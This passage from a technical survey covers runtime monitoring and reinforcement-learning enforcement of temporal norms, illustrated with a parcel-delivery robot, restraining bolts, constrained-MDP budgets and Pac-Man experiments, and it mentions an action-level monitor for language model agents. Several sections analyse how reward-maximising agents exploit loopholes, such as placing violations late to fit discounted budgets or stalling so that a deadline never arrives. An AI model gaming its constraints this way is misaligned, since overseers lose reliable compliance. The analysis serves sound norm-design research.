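Step 1 is the last step at which the robot can comply, by turning round at once and arriving at step 6. At step 2 it is six steps from the address and closing is in five, so it can no longer arrive in time. The observer becomes certain of the breach at step 4, on learning that the robot is four steps away with three left. The formula registers the breach at step 7.

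When the observer can detect the violation depends on what the observer knows. If the observer received a position report at every step, that would be at step 2. An observer who didn't know the closing time could not detect it until step 7, because the office might have stayed open longer. The formula's monitor has neither the floor plan nor the closing time, so at step 2 it must still allow for a continuation in which the robot reaches the address one step later.

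For the cold duty, the gap is usually short. For example, the lid may work loose at step 2 and the parcel become warm at step 3. For the trolley duty, the gap can be infinite. If the robot pushes the trolley into the canal and nothing ever comes out of the canal, the breach is certain at once, but it can never be detected from the formula alone. Knowledge of the environment can give a liveness property bad prefixes that it does not have on its own. This is why the burnt library book looked like an exception in Broersen's discussion of duties without deadlines.

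### Monitors that know the building

*Exploiting Assumptions for Effective Monitoring of Real-Time Properties under Partial Observability* (2024) gives the monitor the missing knowledge as a set of traces that the system might produce, and the monitor ignores every continuation outside this set. In one example, the monitor can reach a definite verdict at time 16 only because it assumes that event *b* cannot occur within ten time units of event *a*. For the robot, the assumptions would be that it moves at most one position per step and that the office closes at step 7. If the monitor also receives a position report at every step, it reaches the verdict at step 2.

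The assumptions may be wrong, so these monitors have an additional verdict for observations that contradict them. Suppose the floor plan omits a lift, and the robot uses it to cover the six remaining positions in three steps. The monitor reports a violation at step 2, but the robot delivers on time at step 5. A monitor that uses only the formula never has to withdraw a verdict in this way.

The formula can also include knowledge about quantities. *Progression- vs Automata-based Anticipatory Monitoring of LTL over Finite Traces (Extended Version)* (Winkler, Klassen and colleagues, 2026) discusses the requirement that a number x increase at every step and equal 2 at some step. If x goes from 0 to 3, no continuation can satisfy this. An ordinary automaton misses the violation because it treats "x has increased" and "x equals 2" as unrelated facts. The paper's method, *progression*, rewrites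 the formula after each step into what remains to be satisfied, then checks whether any continuation can satisfy it. If the formula included the robot's distance, the time to closing and the rule that the distance falls by at most one per step, the check would find no such continuation at step 2.

No algorithm solves the problem for all formulas with arithmetic, but progression terminates on several useful classes of them. In experiments on formulas without arithmetic, progression handled 18% more benchmarks than automata did, but automata were about twice as fast on the benchmarks that both handled.

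If nobody has a model of the system, the monitor can estimate one. *Runtime Verification for LTL in Stochastic Systems* (2025) assumes that the system is an unknown Markov chain, which moves between finitely many states with fixed probabilities. From the run so far, the monitor constructs a chain on which the formula has probability 0 or 1, and it always outputs "false" or "true" with a level of confidence. If the robot has gone back and forth between the charger and the lobby a thousand times without touching the trolley, such a monitor could report that the robot will never return the trolley. The verdict is statistical and depends on the probabilities staying fixed. If the robot is still learning, its behaviour changes, so its past run is weaker evidence of what it will do.

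### When the trace ends

On a finite trace, the trolley duty is definitively satisfied or violated once the trace ends. Winkler and colleagues distinguish four states. A formula is *currently* satisfied or violated if a continuation could still change this, and *permanently* satisfied or violated if none could. They note that every LTLf formula is monitorable in this setting, whereas some LTL formulas are not. The trolley norm is currently violated while the trolley is out and currently satisfied otherwise, and neither state becomes permanent as long as the trace may continue. An extra fact, *last*, marks the final step. If the trolley is out when *last* is true, the robot has violated the norm, so the end of the trace acts as a deadline.

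The choice of final step can therefore create or hide violations. The next table shows the verdicts for four possible final steps in the worse run, where the robot returns the trolley at step 8.

| Final step | Delivery, weak deadline | Delivery, strong deadline | Cold | Trolley |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | no violation | violation | no violation | violation |
| 5 | no violation | violation | violation | violation |
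| 6 | violation | violation | violation | violation |
| 8 | violation | violation | violation | no violation |

If the run stops at step 5, the check misses the late delivery under a weak deadline and reports a violation for the trolley, which the robot was going to return three steps later. For the cold duty, stopping early can hide a later violation but cannot cause a false report of one.

*Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) describes ContrAgent, which checks each action of a language model agent before the agent carries it out and rejects any action that would violate a rule. This can prevent forbidden actions but not omissions, because an omission involves no action to reject. When an agent must respond but has no deadline, the system therefore needs an additional check at the end of the session. If the user leaves before the agent responds, that check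 finds a violation, even though the agent might still have responded in a longer session.

Whether a duty still open at the end of a trace is violated depends on why the trace ended. If the depot shuts down for good, a trolley that is still out will never come back, so the duty to return it is violated. If a training run reaches its limit of 200 steps, the robot's duties are still open. A designer can distinguish these cases by making *last* true only at a genuine end and recording open duties as undecided at a cut-off. If the robot has ten steps for each delivery and picks up a parcel at step 195, the run must continue to step 205 before the monitor can determine whether that duty was violated. The trolley has no return deadline, so no extension is certain to be long enough.

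## What should the agent be charged at each step?

To make a learning robot more punctual, the designer has to detect late deliveries, turn each verdict into a number, and decide at which steps the robot receives it. *Foundations for Restraining Bolts* (De Giacomo, Iocchi and colleagues, 2018) proposed a method that later work on norms has adapted. A *restraining bolt*, named after the device that droid owners in *Star Wars* attach to a droid to limit its actions, is a list of temporal formulas over finite traces, each with a reward. After every step, the bolt checks which formulas are true of the trace so far and adds their rewards to whatever the agent earns from its task.

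One of their examples is a robot that serves drinks and snacks at a party. Its sensors show where the items and the people are. The bolt requires it to bring everyone exactly one drink and one snack and to give no alcohol to minors. Compliance depends on facts the robot cannot sense, such as a guest's age, so the bolt has its own sensors and passes the robot only the rewards and the current state of each automaton.

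### Pairing the robot's state with the automaton's

The robot needs the automaton's state because the same position can call for different actions. In the lobby shortly before closing, it should hurry if the delivery duty is pending, but not if it has no parcel. Q-learning, a common learning algorithm, estimates the return to expect from each action in each state. It assumes that rewards and next states depend only on the current state and action, not on what happened earlier. The *product construction* restores this property by treating the environment's state s and the automata's states q₁, …, q_N as one combined state. Each step then goes as follows:

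1. The agent observes (q₁, …, q_N, s) and chooses an action.
2. The environment moves to its next state, which determines the facts true at this step.
3. Each automaton reads these facts and moves to its next state.
4. The agent receives its task reward, plus the reward rᵢ for every automaton whose new state is final.

De Giacomo and colleagues prove that learning under a restraining bolt reduces to ordinary learning over these combined states. They tested the method on the video game Breakout, with a bolt requiring the player to clear the columns of bricks from left to right. One agent could only move its paddle, and another could also shoot. Both learned to follow the rule, but their policies differed.

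Rewarding compliance works less well for norms that apply only under a condition. "Whenever there is a pickup, deliver before closing" is true of every trace without a pickup, so the bolt would reward an idle robot at every step. A simulated merchant lingered to collect such rewards. In 2024, Neufeld and colleagues therefore reversed the scheme with their *normative restraining bolt*, which pairs violation specifications with penalties. In step 4, the agent receives the penalty rᵢ whenever a violation automaton enters a final state, so a robot without a parcel receives neither a penalty nor a reward from the norm.

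They also let formulas refer to actions, since many norms forbid an action rather than a situation. A permission offsets the penalty for a forbidden action. In their merchant game, extracting wood incurs a 100-point penalty, but a second formula gives back 100 points if the merchant has no wood yet. The trained merchant extracted wood exactly once.

### Why the automaton must be reset

A violation automaton can't leave its violated state, so if the agent were charged for each step spent there, an agent that broke a norm once would be charged at every remaining step, whatever it did.

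Neufeld and colleagues illustrate the problem with a "pacifist" merchant, which is penalized 5 points for being in a dangerous area and 120 for failing to give up its goods when bandits attack it there. In their game, the merchant had to cross one dangerous area but could avoid another. It entered the first, gave up its goods when attacked, and then avoided the second, although the route through it offered more resources. Without a reset, the 5-point penalty would have continued at each step after the merchant left the first area. Entering the second would then have added no further penalty, so the merchant would have had no reason to avoid it.

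They use two reset rules:

- After a violation of an achievement or punctual obligation, the automaton returns to its initial state.
- After a violation of a maintenance obligation, it returns to the state it was in just before the violation, because the obligation may still be in force.

In 2025, Neufeld and colleagues built these rules into the product's transitions. The agent incurs the penalty for a step that would take an automaton into a final state, but the automaton goes directly to the reset state instead. The delivery and cold automata therefore use only two states each. The trolley also has two states, so a building with 500 positions gives at most 4,000 combined states, compared with 9,000 when the violated states are included.

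### Consequences for the parcel robot

The consequences below are derivations from the transition tables and the reset rules, not experimental findings.

On the robot's worse run, the delivery automaton is pending until the office closes at step 6. The robot is then charged r, and the automaton returns to idle. Delivering at step 7 leaves the automaton in idle, because only a new pickup leads out of that state. The robot may still earn a task reward for the delivery, but its charge under the norm would be the same if it threw the parcel away.

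This suits the wedding cake, but not most achievement obligations in the Australian telecommunications code, which remain in force after a violation. A designer can keep the duty alive by adding an *overdue* state, with a smaller charge c for each further step of delay:

| State | Facts at this step | Charge | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| pending | δ and α | r | idle |
| pending | δ, no α | r | overdue |
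| overdue | α | 0 | idle |
| overdue | no α | c | overdue |

Suppose r = 10, c = 1 and γ = 0.9. Discounted to the step when the deadline closes, the total penalty is 10 points for delivering one step late and 10 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 19 points for never delivering. The robot therefore saves up to nine points by delivering late rather than never. If it can pick up another parcel while one is overdue, the automaton also needs a state for "one overdue, one pending".

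The maintenance rule works as intended when the parcel becomes warm on the way, but not when it is warm at pickup or at delivery. The next table lists the steps at which the robot is penalized under the duty to keep the parcel cold, with pickup at step 1 and delivery at step 5.

| Parcel is warm at | Return to previous state | Repaired rule |
|---|---|---|
| step 3 | 3 | 3 |
| steps 2 to 5 | 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, … | 2, 3, 4, 5 |
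| steps 1 to 5 | 1 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 |
| step 5 | 5, 6, 7, … | 5 |

If the parcel is warm at pickup, the automaton is idle before the violation, so it returns to idle and never becomes active. The robot can then carry the parcel warm all the way and be charged only once. If the parcel is warm at delivery, the automaton is active before the violation, so it stays active although the duty has ended. The trolley is now empty and "cold" is false, so the robot is charged at every step until it next picks up a cold parcel.

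Changing one rule fixes both cases. After charging for the violation, the automaton moves to the state it would have entered if α had been true at that step. A warm pickup then leads to the active state, and a warm delivery leads to the idle state. During the journey, the new rule gives the same result as the old one.

### Charging for the trolley

The eventual obligation fits neither reset rule. On finite traces, the automaton for ♢(β ∧ □¬α) is in its final state whenever the trolley is out, so the result depends on when the bolt evaluates the formula. These results are also derived.

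| Evaluation | Charges if the trolley returns at step 7 | Charges if it never returns |
|---|---|---|
| At every step, no reset | steps 1 to 6 | every step from 1 |
| At every step, reset to idle | step 1 | step 1 |
| Only at the end of the episode | none | last step |

Without a reset, the robot is charged at every step until it returns the trolley. If it returns the trolley at step 7, it is charged six times even though it meets its duty, but the repeated charge gives it a reason to hurry. With r = 10 and γ = 0.9, these charges total about 42 points, discounted to step 0, compared with 90 if it keeps the trolley forever.

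If the automaton resets to idle, the robot incurs a single penalty when it picks up the trolley instead of one at each step. The automaton then drops the duty, and returning the trolley has no effect. The maintenance rule gives the same result, because the previous state is also idle.

De Giacomo and colleagues mark the final configuration of an episode with a special fact, *Done*, so that the obligation can be evaluated there. This penalizes only a robot that has kept the trolley, but the penalty comes late, or never if the task has no end. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, a 10-point penalty after 200 steps counts for 1.3 points at the start. With γ = 0.9, it counts for less than a hundred-millionth of a point.

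### What a compliant policy minimises

The 2025 paper of Neufeld and colleagues treats each norm as a separate objective alongside the agent's task. For norm i, let Rᵢ be 1 at a step where the automaton registers a violation and 0 otherwise. The *discounted violation count* of a policy π from state s is

Cᵢ(π, s) = E[R_{i,0} + γR_{i,1} + γ²R_{i,2} + …]

where E is the expected value over the runs that π produces, and the second subscript is the step. A policy is *maximally compliant* if, from every state and for every norm, no other policy has a higher expected return when the only reward is −Rᵢ. The paper's theorem is that a maximally compliant policy minimises the discounted violation count of every norm. The proof is short: the return from −Rᵢ is −Cᵢ, and maximising −Cᵢ is the same as minimising Cᵢ.

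Such a policy may not exist. Neufeld and colleagues prove that it does if every state has an action that is optimal for all the norms at once. This condition fails when norms conflict, so their *ordered* normative restraining bolt ranks the norms. The selection starts with all policies and keeps those with the lowest count for the highest-ranked norm, then keeps those among them with the lowest count for the next norm, and so on. At least one policy always remains.

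The theorem is strongest when full compliance is possible. If some policy never violates a norm, the minimum discounted count is zero, and a maximally compliant policy violates that norm with probability zero. When some violations are unavoidable, minimising the discounted count can lead to more of them. With γ = 0.9, one violation at step 0 counts as 1, but two at step 7 count as only 2 × 0.9⁷ ≈ 0.96, so a policy with the two later violations has the lower count.

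The theorem also covers only the violations that the automata register. Suppose the robot's cool box is broken, so the robot can only pick up a parcel that is already warm or one that will be warm from step 2. Under the original reset rule, the already warm parcel is the better choice because it leads to a single charge.

### How large must the charges be?

The theorem describes policies that put the norms first, but the agent still learns from a single sum of task rewards and penalties. If the penalties are too small, it will violate the norms whenever doing so increases that sum. De Giacomo and colleagues did not specify how large the penalties should be, and in 2024 Neufeld and colleagues found theirs by trial and error. Later penalties must be especially large because they are discounted more. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, a penalty at step 500 must be more than 152 points to outweigh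 one point earned at step 0.

The ordered bolt computes the smallest sufficient weights before training. Suppose the robot can choose between three routes and there is no discounting:

| Route | Task reward | Expected violations | Return with weight r |
|---|---|---|---|
| shaded | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| sunny | 10 | 0.2 | 10 − 0.2r |
| car park | 13 | 0.4 | 13 − 0.4r |

The shaded route beats the sunny one if r is above 10 and beats the car park if r is above 12.5, so the weight must be slightly more than 12.5. No value of r makes the sunny route the best of the three, because tossing a coin to choose between the other two gives the same expected number of violations as the sunny route and half a point more reward.

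The policies that are best for at least one choice of weights form the *convex hull*, here the shaded route and the car park. Neufeld and colleagues compute the relevant part of it with *convex hull value iteration*, an algorithm by Barrett and Narayanan that stores a set of value vectors for each state instead of a single number. They then select the policy that respects the ranking of the norms and use a linear program to find the weights with the smallest sum for which this policy beats every other policy on the hull by a small margin ε.

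For the pacifist merchant, this gave weights of 2.9 for entering a dangerous area and 67.7 for keeping its goods during an attack, compared with hand-picked weights of 5 and 120. For the ban on extracting wood, it gave 88.1, compared with 100.

In another case, the merchant had to reach the market before sunset (first priority) and avoid dangerous areas (second priority), but every route to the market led through one. The weights were 15.5 for missing sunset and 57.5 for danger, so the higher-ranked norm had the smaller weight. Staying at home would have incurred the smaller penalty, so the merchant's earnings at the market must have made up the difference. A weight is only the penalty needed to produce the right policy in a particular environment, not a measure of how important the norm is.

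Computing these two weights took about two and a half hours on one processor core and up to 256 GB of memory. The computation is infeasible for larger environments because the hull can contain as many policies as the number of actions raised to the power of the number of combined states, which is about a million with only two actions and 20 states. It happens only once, however, and afterwards the designer can suspend a norm by setting its weight to zero, without retraining the agent.

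In 2026, Neufeld and colleagues replaced the linear program with a search when they moved to Pac-Man and neural networks. For each set of norms, they tried 100 combinations of penalties between 50 and 5,000, trained five policies per combination, and scored the policies on compliance and points earned. Training one policy for 20 million steps takes about five hours on one core, so the most demanding searches would take around 2,500 core-hours. In the merchant game, the search found different penalties from the linear program but led to the same policy.

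They also abandoned the strict ranking of norms. Under such a ranking, a self-driving car that must above all avoid collisions does best to stay in the garage, because any trip carries some risk. Their score therefore lets a large improvement on a lower-ranked norm outweigh a slight deterioration on a higher-ranked one. *Built to Behave* (Tulcan, 2026) instead uses a bolt that permits violations when the values behind the norms justify them.

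### A budget instead of a price

An agent will accept a penalty if it gains enough reward elsewhere. In a constrained MDP, the designer instead sets a budget for how much violation to tolerate, without needing to know how much the agent could gain from it. Many algorithms still use a penalty internally and adjust its size during training until violations are within the budget. The agent may exceed the budget in the meantime. *Synthesizing Safe Policies under Probabilistic Constraints* (2020) states that its algorithm ensures safety only once it has converged.

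Discounting makes such budgets much looser than they look. Suppose each violation costs 1, γ is 0.99 and the budget is 0.01. A violation at step t has a discounted cost of 0.99ᵗ, which falls below 0.01 at t = 459. The robot can therefore violate the norm once in every run, rather than in at most one run out of a hundred, as long as it does so at step 459 or later. If it complies through step 916, it can violate the norm at every step from then on, because the total discounted cost of those violations is less than 0.01.

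For the parcel robot, this affects the delivery duty most, because the charge comes only when the office closes. If the office closes at step 500 and every 500 steps after that, the robot can miss *every* deadline and stay within the budget, since 0.99⁵⁰⁰ + 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ + … ≈ 0.0066. A warm parcel at step 3 adds a charge of 0.97, almost a hundred times the budget.

*Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses the same property to save computation. When costs are discounted, its method can drop all later steps once the remaining costs add up to less than a chosen error ε. This approximation is reasonable if the discounted cost is what matters, but for a norm that should bind equally every day, it would leave out most of the days.

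Some authors derive the budget from an acceptable frequency of violations. *Feasible Actor-Critic* (2021) converts a rate of 0.1 violations per step into a discounted budget of 0.1/(1 − 0.99) = 10. The conversion assumes violations are spread evenly over the run, but a reward-maximising agent has no reason to spread them evenly. With a budget of 10, it could comply for the first 230 steps and violate the norm at every step after that.

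### Counts and probabilities

*Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024) distinguishes several kinds of limit, including limits on expected discounted cost, on average cost and on the probability of a high total cost. The choice makes a large difference for late violations. Here is how four limits of 0.01 treat a policy that always commits one violation, at step 459 of a 1,000-step run:

| Limit applies to | Value | Within the limit? |
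|---|---|---|
| Expected discounted count, γ = 0.99 | 0.0099 | yes |
| Expected total count | 1 | no |
| Expected count per step | 0.001 | yes |
| Probability of any violation | 1 | no |

The same paper also describes *instantaneous* constraints, which must hold at every step. These suit the cold duty because the robot can usually still change the temperature. For the delivery duty, an instantaneous ban on violations takes effect only at closing, when it is too late to deliver.

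The total count of violations treats early and late ones alike. *Synthesizing Safe Policies under Probabilistic Constraints* uses it for requirements of the form "always φ", with a cost of 1 for each state where φ is false. The total is zero exactly when the run satisfies the requirement, and otherwise it gives the learner more information than a yes or no.

A policy can keep its expected total cost within budget and still far exceed the budget in some episodes. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (2026) gives the example of a policy that has no cost in 90 of 100 episodes and a cost of 100 in each of the other ten. Its average cost of 10 is well within a budget of 25, but in one episode out of ten the cost is four times the budget. The paper also notes that the implementations it examines train their value functions on discounted costs but evaluate policies on undiscounted totals, so an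 agent can appear compliant in training and exceed its limit in evaluation.

A limit on the probability of any violation comes closest to what "at most one run in a hundred" means. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls such problems quite challenging to solve directly and reports that most work uses approximations or extra assumptions. A common approach is to limit the expected number of violations instead. This is safe because the probability of at least one violation is never higher than the expected number, but it may be far too strict if violations tend to occur together.

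Alternatively, a violation automaton can make the expected undiscounted cost exactly equal to the probability of a violation, provided that it stays in its violated state and the robot incurs a cost of 1 only on first entering that state. But this brings back the problem of the pacifist merchant, since violations after the first add no cost.

*Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control* (2026) found a related effect in controllers that minimise cost under a limit on the probability of violation. In the simplest test environment, the average cost was 16.38 for runs that satisfied the constraint and only 0.96 for runs that violated it. The controllers used the permitted violations to reduce their overall cost. The paper instead optimises only the cost of runs that satisfy the constraint, so a violation no longer brings any benefit. In the same environment, this change raised the average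 cost of violating runs to 6.85 and hardly affected that of the others.

*Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers runs with steps 0 to T and a tolerated violation probability p. An unsafe step costs 1 − p/(T + 1), a safe step costs −p/(T + 1), and the expected total must not exceed zero. Without discounting, the expected number of unsafe steps is then at most p, so the probability of any unsafe step is also at most p. If the learning algorithm needs discounted costs, the designer can tighten the limit on the expected total to compensate.

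With discounting, this guarantee is only approximate. The error goes to zero as γ approaches 1, but it can be large in long runs. For γ = 0.99, T = 500 and p = 0.01, a policy could violate the norm at the last step with probability 0.30 and still meet the constraint.

The paper's correction amounts to a discounted budget of pγᵀ, as if every violation came at the last step, where it counts least. In this example the budget would be 0.000066, and the robot could no longer plan to miss a deadline at step 500. The correction limits early violations more tightly than late ones, and it works only if the run has a known maximum length.

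### Keeping the norm out of the reward

Makarova and Abbas (2025), in *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, keep the norm as a logical formula rather than translating it into costs. They describe a home care robot that earns rewards for finishing its tasks quickly. Social expectations govern the order of the tasks: breakfast follows the shower on most days, and medication follows breakfast except on fasting days. They argue that it is hard to design a single reward function that balances all this, whereas a designer can write each expectation directly as a formula.

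Their constraints have the form P≥λ(Φ U Ψ), which is true if a run satisfies "Φ until Ψ" with probability at least λ. For the parcel robot, P≥0.95(¬closing U delivery) requires delivery no later than closing in at least 95% of runs, which is the inclusive, strong reading of the deadline. The probability involves no discounting, so a deadline missed at step 500 counts the same as one missed at step 6.

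The algorithm starts from a policy that satisfies the constraint and improves it one state at a time:

1. It computes the probability of satisfying the until-formula from each state under the current policy.
2. For the state under review, it computes what this probability would be after each available action.
3. It discards the actions for which the probability is below λ.
4. From the remaining actions, it chooses the one with the highest expected return, and changes the policy only if this is an improvement.

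Makarova and Abbas state a theorem that the resulting policy satisfies the constraint and that no permitted change at a single state would improve it. A policy that differs at several states may still be better. In a six-state grid, the algorithm stopped at such a local optimum. Adding random choices helped it escape, but for an "until" constraint it found the best policy in at most 42 of 100 runs.

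The test in step 3 also appears to have a gap, because it compares λ with the probability from the state under review, not from the start. Suppose the robot must deliver on time with probability at least 0.4, and the lift out of the depot breaks down half the time and strands it. From the lift exit, a direct corridor always gets the robot there on time, while a detour for a high-reward errand does so with probability 0.4. With the corridor, the probability from the start is 0.5, which satisfies the constraint. The detour passes the test at the lift exit but lowers the probability from the start to 0.2, which violates the constraint. Recomputing the probability from the start before accepting each change would prevent this.

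The method requires the environment's transition probabilities, which a robot learning by trial and error does not have. A restraining bolt needs only the facts at each step, so it also works where nobody can calculate the probability of a late delivery.

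## Can a learning agent link a late penalty to an earlier omission?

A restraining bolt penalizes the robot for a late delivery when the office closes, which is too late for the robot to correct it. To deliver on time in future, the robot has to learn which earlier steps led to the penalty, a problem called *temporal credit assignment*. Omissions make this harder because no single action caused the penalty. The robot may have recharged, waited for a lift and gone to the wrong floor, none of which breaks a rule.

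The robot that set off in the wrong direction had its last chance to comply at step 1 and received the penalty at step 7. The length of this gap depends on how long compliance takes. A robot that needs 20 steps to reach the office has its last chance about 20 steps before closing, and if it misses that chance, it receives the same penalty whatever it does next.

Discounting makes the charge look smaller from a distance. The table shows what a penalty of 50 points is worth at earlier steps.

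| Steps before the deadline | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 |
| 10 | 17.4 | 45.2 |
| 20 | 6.1 | 40.9 |
| 50 | 0.26 | 30.3 |

With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, a robot 20 steps from the office will run an errand worth 7 points even if that means losing its last chance to comply. This policy maximises its discounted sum of rewards, so the choice is not a failure to learn.

A maintenance obligation usually has no such gap between omission and penalty, because the penalty comes as soon as the parcel gets warm. But a gap can still occur, for example when a robot leaves the depot without an ice pack and its parcel gets warm 20 steps later.

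### How a penalty spreads backwards

Even with little discounting, the learner needs many trials to trace a late penalty to its cause. After each step, Q-learning moves its estimate for the action just taken towards

R + γ max Q(s′, a′)

where R is the reward received, s′ is the next state, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available there. Information therefore moves back one step at a time, and only through the *best* action in the next state.

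Suppose the robot is too far from the office one step before closing, can move in four directions, and starts with all its estimates at zero. It goes north and incurs the penalty of 50. The estimate for going north falls, but the other three are still zero, so the maximum stays at zero and the penalty doesn't affect the estimate for the previous move. The robot has to miss the deadline from this position once in each direction before the maximum falls and the penalty can affect that earlier estimate. The same process then begins one step earlier.

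A forbidden action is much easier to learn about, because a single trial lowers the estimate for that action. Rewards also spread more easily than penalties, because one successful action can raise the maximum.

### A merchant who must arrive before sundown

In an early test of a deadline, Neufeld and colleagues (2024) gave a simulated merchant a penalty of 50 if it failed to visit the market between leaving home and sundown. Without norms, the merchant took the route with the most resources and fought the bandits on the way. After 5,000 training episodes with the deadline, it took a shorter, less profitable route and arrived in time.

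The result shows that ordinary Q-learning can connect a penalty at sundown with an earlier choice of route. But the game makes this fairly easy, because the merchant cannot turn back and has few ways to waste time. The paper shows only one path for the trained merchant and gives no violation rates or learning curve for this norm, so readers cannot tell how much training the deadline required.

### Pac-Man with a deadline

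The 2026 Pac-Man study by Neufeld and colleagues provides much better evidence, because it compares a deadline with a simple ban in the same game. The maze has 55 food pellets, two ghosts that wander at random, and two power pellets. Pac-Man earns 10 points for each food pellet and 500 for clearing the maze. He loses 1 point for each step and 500 for colliding with a ghost, which also ends the game. After eating a power pellet, he can eat ghosts for a short time, earning 200 points for each.

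The deadline norm, called *hungry*, requires Pac-Man to eat a ghost before its score reaches 100. If Pac-Man eats no ghost, the score cannot reach 100 before step 12. Before the deadline, the agent has to find a power pellet and catch a ghost, but each food pellet it eats earns an immediate reward and brings the deadline nearer. The ban, called *vegan*, forbids eating any ghost, and each ghost eaten is a separate violation.

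Eating a ghost almost always also takes the score past 100, so the agent fulfils the obligation on the same step as the deadline. Under the paper's exclusive formula, this would be a violation. The violation rates below are low, so the software must in effect use the inclusive reading.

The study compares two neural-network learning methods. A *deep Q-network* (DQN) estimates the value of each action, as Q-learning does, and trains on steps drawn from a memory of recent experience. *Proximal policy optimization* (PPO) adjusts the policy directly, making actions more likely if they turned out better than expected, and limits the size of each change. The input consists of 83 features of the game, such as the score and the ghosts' positions, together with the state of each violation automaton.

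For each combination of norms and method, the researchers trained 20 policies and tested each of them on 10,000 games.

| Norms | Method | Training steps (millions) | Games in which the deadline norm was violated | Ghosts eaten per game | Games won |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | DQN | 20 | 64.7% | 3.71 | 84% |
| none | PPO | 20 | 72.7% | 3.64 | 85% |
| ban | DQN | 2.5 | – | 0.009 | 93% |
| ban | PPO | 5 | – | 0.005 | 89% |
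| deadline | DQN | 20 | 12.1% | not reported | 82% |
| deadline | PPO | 10 | 5.6% | not reported | 83% |
| both | DQN | 20 | 40.6% | 0.093 | 18% |
| both | PPO | 20 | 3.6% | 1.03 | 82% |

Training under the deadline took eight times as many steps as training under the ban with DQN and twice as many with PPO. Training under the ban removed more than 99.7% of the violations that agents without norms committed, whereas training under the deadline removed 81% with DQN and 92% with PPO. Part of this difference arises because avoiding ghosts is easier than catching one in time, which is unrelated to delay.

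Discounting can't explain much of the gap between the methods. The researchers used the default settings of a standard software library, which include γ = 0.99, so a penalty 12 steps away keeps 89% of its value. A more likely explanation, which the paper does not test, is that DQN passes a penalty back one step per update, whereas PPO evaluates an action by the rewards over many later steps.

### When eating a ghost is both required and forbidden

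Under both norms, Pac-Man does best by eating exactly one ghost before reaching 100 points, because the researchers ranked the deadline above the ban. PPO came close, eating an average of 1.03 ghosts per game. It ate more than one in 5.6% of games, and in 1.6% it missed the deadline but ate a ghost anyway.

DQN violated the deadline norm in 40.6% of games and won only 18%. The violation rate understates how badly it did. It ate 0.093 ghosts per game, so it ate a ghost in at most 9.3% of games. That leaves at least 50.1% of games in which Pac-Man neither ate a ghost nor violated the deadline norm, which is possible only if its score never reached 100. These games count as compliant with both norms because the deadline never arrived.

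The paper does not report whether the agent stalled in these games or died early. The average score of 44 shows that some of the games it failed to win did not end in a collision with a ghost. A win without eating ghosts earns at most 995 points, and a death before reaching 100 points leaves a score below −400. If every lost game had ended in a collision, the average would have been at most about −6. To reach 44, Pac-Man must have survived without winning in at least a tenth of all games, though these need not be among the games in which it stayed below 100 points. Because the figures are averages over 20 policies, some policies may have worked well while others failed completely.

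The comparison is somewhat unfair to DQN, because the researchers had searched for the best penalties using PPO and then reused them for DQN. The choice of penalties clearly matters, since under the deadline and a milder ban that permits eating blue ghosts, DQN violated the deadline in 17.3% of games with one set of penalties and 7.8% with another. With the full ban, the deadline and a further duty to stop for a turn after eating a ghost, DQN's violation rate was 11.9% and it won 77% of games. DQN can therefore learn to meet a deadline that conflicts with a ban, but less reliably than PPO.

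### Learning from the screen

In another experiment, DQN received two consecutive greyscale images of the game, to show movement, instead of the 83 features. The network still received the automaton states separately. Under the ban alone, the agent ate 0.0009 ghosts per game. Under the deadline alone, it violated the norm in 13.9% of games, close to the 12.1% with features, but won only 65%. The best policy had a violation rate of 7.4% and won 86% of games.

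When the deadline and the ban applied together, training from images did not produce good policies, and the paper omits these results. Neufeld and colleagues attribute the failure to the delayed penalty. The agent loses points as soon as it eats a ghost, but it is penalized for not eating one only when the score reaches 100, so it has trouble linking that penalty to the earlier omission.

This explanation is plausible, but delay cannot be the only cause, because the agent learned the same deadline from images when there was no ban. The conflict may make the delayed penalty harder to learn from, since an agent that quickly learns to avoid ghosts rarely sees a game in which eating one prevents the penalty. The image experiments also used only DQN, which had already struggled with this combination when given the features. Moving the deadline to 50 or 200 points, or training PPO on images, would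 help separate these causes.

### Giving the learner the right state

The product construction lets the learner observe which duties are open without changing which policy is best. But the Pac-Man agents already had this information, so it is not enough for linking a late penalty to an earlier omission.

For an achievement obligation, the learner also benefits from information about how near the deadline is. A countdown automaton provides this for a clock deadline, and the score provided it in Pac-Man. The automaton for "before closing" does not provide it, because it has only one pending state.

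*What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Alcaraz, 2026) describes a simulated taxi that must pick up a passenger and drive to a building without speeding, stopping on the road or driving on the pavement. Exceptions to the first two prohibitions depend on the time of day. The agent has only a rough measure of time, the step number divided by five, so it can't tell when morning is about to turn into day. After two million training steps it committed no violations, but it scored 77 out of a possible 79 points because it took a step back at the wrong moment instead of picking up its passenger.

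In a variant where waiting before the pickup is not penalized, the taxi learned to wait until evening, when a taxi with a passenger may speed. It thus connected an early delay with a later advantage. These norms are prohibitions with timed exceptions, so the experiments do not show whether the agent could also have learned from a late penalty for an omission.

### Moving the signal without changing the best policy

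*Potential-based shaping* adds rewards that make progress visible earlier. The designer assigns a number Φ, called a potential, to each state, and every transition from q to q′ earns an additional

F = γΦ(q′) − Φ(q)

Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell showed in 1999 that such additions do not change which policies are optimal. Over a run, the additions cancel out except for a term that depends only on the starting state.

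Suppose the penalty for a late delivery is 50, γ = 0.9, and the designer chooses Φ(idle) = 0 and Φ(pending) = −50. The automaton returns to idle after a violation.

| Event | Original reward | Shaping reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pickup | 0 | −45 | −45 |
| One step of waiting | 0 | +5 | +5 |
| Delivery in time | 0 | +50 | +50 |
| Closing without delivery | −50 | +50 | 0 |

The robot now loses points as a deposit at pickup and gets them back on delivery. This makes learning easier because the robot receives a reward when it complies, and that reward spreads back to earlier steps as soon as the robot has found one successful action. The five points for waiting only offset the discount, so they give the robot no incentive to delay. Delivering now earns 50, and delivering one step later earns 5 + 0.9 × 50 = 50.

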